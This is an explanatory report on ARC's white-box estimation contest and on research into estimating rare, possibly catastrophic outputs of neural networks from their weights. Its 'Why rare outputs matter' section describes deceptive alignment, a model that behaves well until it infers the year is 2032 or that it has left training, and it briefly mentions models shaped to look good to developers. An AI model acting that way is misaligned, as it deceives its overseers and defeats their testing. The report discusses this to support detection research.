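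*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the participant skye_nygaard (2026), reported an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with this approach, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's plain Monte Carlo reference. According to jamesrahenry, another participant proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed set of the same number of directions, with non-negative weights, can do more than about 0.02% better on average.

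Samplers also reduced the computation in each run. Many neurons in a deep ReLU network output zero for almost every input, and a sampler can find them in a small trial and leave them out. Pepper found that this cuts a run from 4.2 million FLOPs to about 2.2 million, so almost twice as many runs fit in the same compute budget.

Some entries used both approaches. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi combined structured sampling with an analytic calculation of the early layers and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. The analytic part estimates how far off the sampled averages are at layer 9, which the program uses to correct the final result. In the team's tests, this correction reduced the error by about 18%. The team disclosed using LLMs in the work.

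The best public score after the organisers' final check was much lower, at 1.85 × 10⁻⁸. The entrant had not published the method, but jamesrahenry thought its compute use looked like that of structured sampling.

Other participants abandoned analytic methods during the contest. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* began with covariance propagation and failed three times to improve that method's treatment of ReLU. It then switched to sampling with pairs of opposite inputs and scored 23 times better.

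### Cumulant methods at 32 layers

Henry traced the failure of covariance propagation to errors that build up from layer to layer. Given the true means and covariances of a layer's inputs, a single step of a K = 2 method had an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ at layer 32. When the method ran through all the layers on its own estimates, the error was 52 times larger.

The errors also partly cancel, which makes them hard to repair. Replacing the estimated covariances with the true ones at every layer raised the final error from 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, because the covariance errors had been offsetting errors in the means. Henry got better results by fitting 512 correction coefficients to the method's behaviour on other random networks. Combined with a small sampling run, these corrections reduced the error by a factor of about 8.4. The official score was 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ after a change in the FLOP accounting,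 according to an erratum to Henry's *Phase 1 write-up*.

Team Puffi also entered an estimator that takes no samples when it runs. *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, written by Cipo for the team, describes the estimator and discloses the use of LLMs in the research and writing. The estimator tracks cumulants up to the third order, much like ARC's K = 3 method. Storing the fourth-order cumulants would take far too much memory, so after each layer the estimator approximates them from at most four matrices. Each matrix describes one way the covariances could vary, and the estimator combines the matrices using coefficients fitted in advance on other random networks.

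The team compared several methods on the same 30 networks. The table gives their errors at layer 32 relative to plain sampling with the full budget:

| Method | Relative error | Share of FLOP budget |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's factorised K = 3 | about 13 | 37% |
| ARC's factorised K = 4 | about 5.7 | about 100 times the budget |
| Team Puffi's estimator | 2.9 | 50% |
| Plain sampling | 1 | 100% |
| Structured sampling | 0.37 | 100% |

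Team Puffi's estimator had 77% less error than K = 3 and 48% less than K = 4, but its error was still 7.9 times that of structured sampling. Part of this gap is because the samplers used about twice as many FLOPs. With half as many runs, plain sampling would have twice the error, and the estimator's error would be about 1.5 times that of plain sampling instead of 2.9 times.

Cipo also tested the conjecture about depth by fitting the slopes freely between layers 8 and 32. The error grew as depth to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. For the team's estimator, the power was 2.21. All the networks had width 256, so the fit does not test the other half of the conjecture, that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width.

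Pepper, whose report lists Claude Opus 5 as an author, tried a different remedy. The estimator combines approximate cumulants with corrections that a neural network learned from about 500,000 random networks. Its error was 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, while quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of FLOPs had an error 3.9 times smaller. Removing the part of the learned corrections that used 61% of the billed compute changed the estimator's error by only 0.02%.

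### Tests with perfect means and covariances

To see how much such an estimator could improve, Pepper gave a version of it the true means and second moments at every layer. The error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, 4.7 times lower than that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of FLOPs. Supplying only the true means or only the true second moments helped much less. Even with both, the advantage in the official score would have been only a factor of 1.4 to 2, because the scoring rule does not reward using less than a tenth of the budget.

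jamesrahenry reports a similar test by the participant trim_qewas. Using the true means and covariances at every layer gave a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which was about fifth place at the time. Adding the true third and fourth cumulants of each individual neuron improved the score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹, but the leading entry's score was still 5.4 times better. This seemed to show that no estimator of this type could reach the top of the leaderboard.

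That comparison is out of date. The test's companion volume, *Everything we measured on the White-Box ARC Estimation Challenge*, dates from 17 August 2026. The next day, jamesrahenry reported that a final rescoring had removed two top entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. The best remaining score is 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, and an estimator with perfect means and covariances would still be about three times worse. With the individual third and fourth cumulants added, it would have led by a factor of more than two. No entrant knew how to compute these values accurately within the budget, so the test gives a limit for such methods rather than an achieved result.

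### Wider and shallower networks in Phase 2

After samplers did best in Phase 1, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, which lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

*Everything we tried*, an interim report by the participant 504aldo, suggests that the change had a large effect. It describes a K = 3 estimator that ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Claude wrote all of the estimator's code under 504aldo's direction. ARC's factorised K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget at this size. 504aldo rearranged the algebra so that the computation used half the budget, with an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

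A rough approximation of the fourth-order cumulants then halved the error. It sets the part that takes the most computation equal to the covariances multiplied by a single number for each layer. 504aldo found this rule by experiment and could not explain why it works. Compressing the information from earlier layers and multiplying matrices more efficiently reduced the computation to 25% of the budget. The final error was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for ARC's covariance propagation. The score was about 200 times better than plain sampling's.

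These figures also allow a rough check of the conjecture about depth and width. In Team Puffi's Phase 1 comparison, the K = 3 error was about 13 times that of plain sampling with the full budget. In Phase 2, the K = 3 error before the fourth-order addition was about 27 times smaller than that of plain sampling. Both budgets allow about the same number of runs, so the K = 3 error relative to sampling fell by a factor of roughly 350, compared with 8³ = 512 for the conjectured bound. The agreement is good given that the numbers come from two different implementations, but two network shapes are too few to establish the formula.

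The leaders on 10 September had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used about 15% of the budget. 504aldo did not know their methods, so it is unclear whether cumulant propagation was the best approach even for these networks. Both 504aldo and Team Puffi relied on constants fitted to other random networks. ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on such constants or on sampling, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

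All of these scores come from public leaderboards, where entrants can tune their programs to the test networks. In Phase 1, marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. The organisers planned to rerun the entries on new networks to decide the prizes. AIcrowd was still running this evaluation for Phase 1 when Phase 2 began. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, no private results for Phase 1 and no final results for Phase 2 had been found.

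## Rare outputs, training and the step to trained networks

The contest scored estimates of ordinary averages. ARC is more interested in low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. This chance is the mean, over random inputs, of a function that is 1 when the output occurs and 0 otherwise, so cumulant propagation can estimate it like any other mean.

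### Why rare outputs matter

Ordinary training corrects only behaviour that appears on the training inputs. If a model does something harmful on one input in a billion, training may never include such an input, and the behaviour then remains. It can still cause harm after release, when a widely used model may process far more inputs than it did in training. The inputs can also change, either because an attacker searches for ones that trigger the behaviour or because the world changes.

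In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well unless it infers from an input that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while the evidence suggests that it is still in training. To catch it by testing, a developer would need documents that convincingly seem to come from 2032, and a capable model might detect the mistakes in forged ones. A method that works from the weights might find the date check without a perfect forgery, because the check is part of the network's computation.

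Such a method still needs a distribution of inputs in which the trigger can occur. Hilton suggests randomising the details that a forger cannot know, such as the president's name, so that a few documents are correct by chance. If, for example, three neurons each detect one correct detail, an estimator could determine from the weights that the harmful output follows when all three fire, even if nobody has an input that makes them fire together.

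Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a similar example, in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see the catastrophe once, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition separately.

Someone in Hilton's audience asked why the probability on an ordinary distribution should be evidence about the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton answered that any form of adversarial training has the same difficulty, because the developer has to think of plausible situations first, and admitted that this might not be a very good answer. With the method, the developer no longer has to find a harmful input but still has to find a distribution that contains one.

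Plain sampling nearly always misses such events, and when it does catch one, it greatly overestimates the probability. In 5,695 runs, an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000 occurs 0.01 times on average. A single occurrence gives an estimate of 1/5,695, which is a hundred times too high. The root mean squared error of sampling is ten times the true probability, while always guessing zero gives an error equal to the true probability.

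### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu of the 2026 paper.) The rare event was the model giving a particular token, such as "tree", the highest score as the next token. The inputs came from eight distributions, including random English words and fragments of Python code. In all eight, every token was independent of the others. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with 2³² runs. Each method was allowed only 2¹⁶ runs, or about 65,000.

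Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. For example, an input that is a thousand times more likely under the new distribution counts for a thousandth as much each time it is drawn. The first method uses gradients to estimate how much each token raises the target's score, and makes helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

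The other two methods use activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton's term for fitting a distribution to the network's internal values or scores on ordinary inputs and using it to estimate the rare probability. The simpler one treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as roughly Gaussian. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each vector of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Sorting the values lets it count the successes without checking every pair.

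Importance sampling did best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The Gaussian method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is larger for underestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and many methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose three constants they had fitted to the true probabilities.

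In practice, nobody would have those true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they never found an input that produced the token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave no zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

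Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, generates variations on them and repeats. Nine stages with a probability of a tenth each would reach 10⁻⁹. Under a roughly symmetric loss, this method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the third. When the loss penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat this method. Importance sampling's lead in the original test therefore depends partly on the scoring.

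Another reason Wu and Hilton kept working on the weaker approach is that an importance sampler has to find inputs that produce the event, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, the hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training to reduce an importance-sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training, while training to reduce an estimate that comes from the network's internal structure would be new.

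### Deduction-projection estimators

Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), places these methods in a wider family. Wu distinguishes deductive estimates, which follow from the structure of a computation, from inductive ones, which generalise from observed cases. A deduction-projection estimator models the network one layer at a time. It works out what its model of one layer implies about the next, then replaces the result with the best fit from a simple family of distributions, which in covariance propagation is the Gaussians. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is a related but much simpler method that samples the network as usual and makes its simplifying assumption only at the last layer.

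The thesis also shows how badly a deductive estimate can fail when it misses a connection. A completed Sudoku grid has 27 constraints, one for each row, column and box. Treating them all as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Filling in the boxes correctly first, and then treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

### Rare outputs of random networks

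*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tests cumulant propagation itself on rare events, in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They ran the factorised algorithm with K = 3, which used about as many FLOPs as sampling with 5,695 inputs.

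For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%, whereas the calculation above gives about 1,000% for sampling. The algorithm outperformed every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, or about 1 in 57 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

The third cumulant has a large effect this far from the mean. Suppose that the threshold lies a standard deviations above the mean of its input, and write s for the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Leaving out fourth-order terms, the estimated probability is

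1 − Φ(a) + s(a² − 1)φ(a)/6.

With s = 0.1 and a threshold at the mean, the correction changes the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.493. At four standard deviations, it roughly doubles the estimate, from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. With s = −0.1 at that same threshold, the corrected probability is slightly negative, so the fault in the 2022 algorithm can recur in the tails.

Two baselines show where the accuracy comes from. One estimates the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples, then treats that input as Gaussian. It did about as well as the same Gaussian approximation with the mean and variance from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from the missing higher cumulants. The other baseline also estimates the third cumulant from samples. It did better than the Gaussian one but worse than cumulant propagation, which evidently computes the third cumulant more accurately.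 For a nearly Gaussian variable, estimating s from 5,695 samples gives a typical error of about 0.03. By the formula above, this error alone changes an estimate of 1 in 570,000 by about half.

The comparison did not include importance sampling, which performed best in Wu and Hilton's test. It therefore shows a large advantage over plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but does not establish one over the best sampling methods for rare events.

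### Training on the estimate

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it directly, which ARC calls mechanistic training. In principle, mechanistic training could train a model to avoid a harmful output that never occurred during training, because the estimated loss would include that output's probability.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried the idea on distillation, which means training one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, the loss is

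E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation can estimate every term on the right by treating the two networks as one network with a shared input. The researchers compared this with stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, a size chosen so that each step took a similar number of FLOPs.

Mechanistic training worked but was slightly less efficient over the 256 steps than training with a sampled loss. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, their guarantees cover random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. Second, the mechanistic estimate has no noise, but its bias can push every step in the same wrong direction, whereas a sampled loss is right on average, so its errors tend to cancel across steps. The experiment did not involve a rare event, so it does not test the benefit that ARC most wants from mechanistic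 training.

According to Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues trained small networks in a similar way in 2022, on tasks such as MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Fischer's group described each class of images by its own cumulants and propagated these through the network. Gabriel Wu's thesis reports a clearer advantage, for small recurrent networks on a toy algorithmic task. A tiny change in the weights usually changes none of a network's answers on a sample, so the measured accuracy gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Gradient descent can instead use a deductive estimate of the accuracy over all inputs, and training on this estimate often achieved higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

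### Why trained networks are harder

In a wide random network, cumulants generally shrink as their order rises, so the algorithm can drop those above order K. Training can break this pattern. If nine independent variables are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a tenth is their product, then any nine of the ten are independent. Every joint cumulant of two to nine different variables is therefore zero, but the joint cumulant of all ten is 1. An estimator that stops at third order would treat all ten as independent and estimate the mean of their product as 0, although the product is always 1.

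Random weights are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, but training could produce it if it lowered the loss. Raising K to 10 would be impractical because a layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants. The estimator therefore needs information about which few of them matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to supply this information as "advice", which a second algorithm would update after every step of gradient descent. ARC compares this plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update to the advice is the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

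ARC has studied one small case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which gradient descent trains only the second layer of weights. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case, because for some second-layer weights the low-order cumulants are not the largest. Instead, ARC approximates the network by a polynomial and uses the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The mean then depends on an infinite sum over combinations of these coefficients. In 2025 ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was extremely wide compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme widths.

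### The matching sampling principle

This work is motivated by a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation about as short as the weights themselves. Given that explanation, the estimator can match sampling at any level of accuracy ε. The estimator must be mechanistic and may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. Its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of one run, which is what 1/ε² samples achieve.

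ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Suppose a network with n input bits outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, and the only other evidence is a simple argument that its average is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests justify changing the estimate only for those hundred inputs.

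As stated so far, the conjecture could be satisfied by an explanation that contains the answer. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value of the first part and has to estimate the average output over the second. Its error is averaged over values of the first part, and a short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them.

The argument for the conjecture is that a result too unlikely to be chance must have a reason. Suppose a simple estimate gives a circuit with 100 input bits a 50% chance of outputting 1, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The reason might be that several gates share inputs, and the explanation can then include the resulting correlations. Or it might be that only the first ten bits matter and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only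 has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination with far fewer runs than sampling needs.

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the conjecture requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training, in time proportional to the training time. ARC would consider doubling the total computation a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

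Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post that gives one researcher's view, explains why the estimation algorithm should follow the training instead of analyzing the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would find it, but an analysis that followed the training could record each piece of structure as it formed.

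ARC's best guess is that this record should be a kind of compression. The advice would describe a structured distribution from which the actual weights look like a typical random draw. An estimator could then use the structure and treat the rest as random, as it now treats all the weights. One difficulty is that a short description can take a long time to use. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe the game-playing network AlphaZero, but recovering its weights from them means repeating the whole training. The post suggests that the advice might need a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. ARC also doubts that compressing the weights is quite the right idea, because if a network first applied a hard-to-invert function to its own weights, the structure that mattered would be in the function's output.

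### Objections and replies

The matching sampling principle is unproved and very ambitious. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues point out that it would let researchers estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. It is also hard to refute, since ARC can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. The version that limits the time for finding the explanation is easier to test. ARC's solved cases include random networks, random logical formulas and matrices of random signs. They support the principle for random problems but provide little evidence about problems whose structure was selected by training.

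Another objection is that the algorithm starts from an exact description of the inputs, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* replies that it is safe to learn this distribution from samples, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while only deliberate data poisoning would shape the world's data that way. The estimator would fit a distribution to the samples and analyse the model mechanistically on that distribution.

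In a simple case, this uses the data much better. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and the aim is to estimate how often they exceed 3. Estimating the mean and calculating the probability from it gives a mean squared error about 69 times lower than counting the samples above 3. But the gain depends on the inputs being Gaussian, and a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape matters most in the tails. The post says that ARC has spent very little time on this problem or on defining which outputs count as good or catastrophic. The probability of such outputs can't be estimated without that definition.

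The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan for extending its success with random networks to trained ones, but no result. ARC says in the post that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure. It says that good toy examples would help greatly, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". The post was still the newest on ARC's blog in mid-November 2026.
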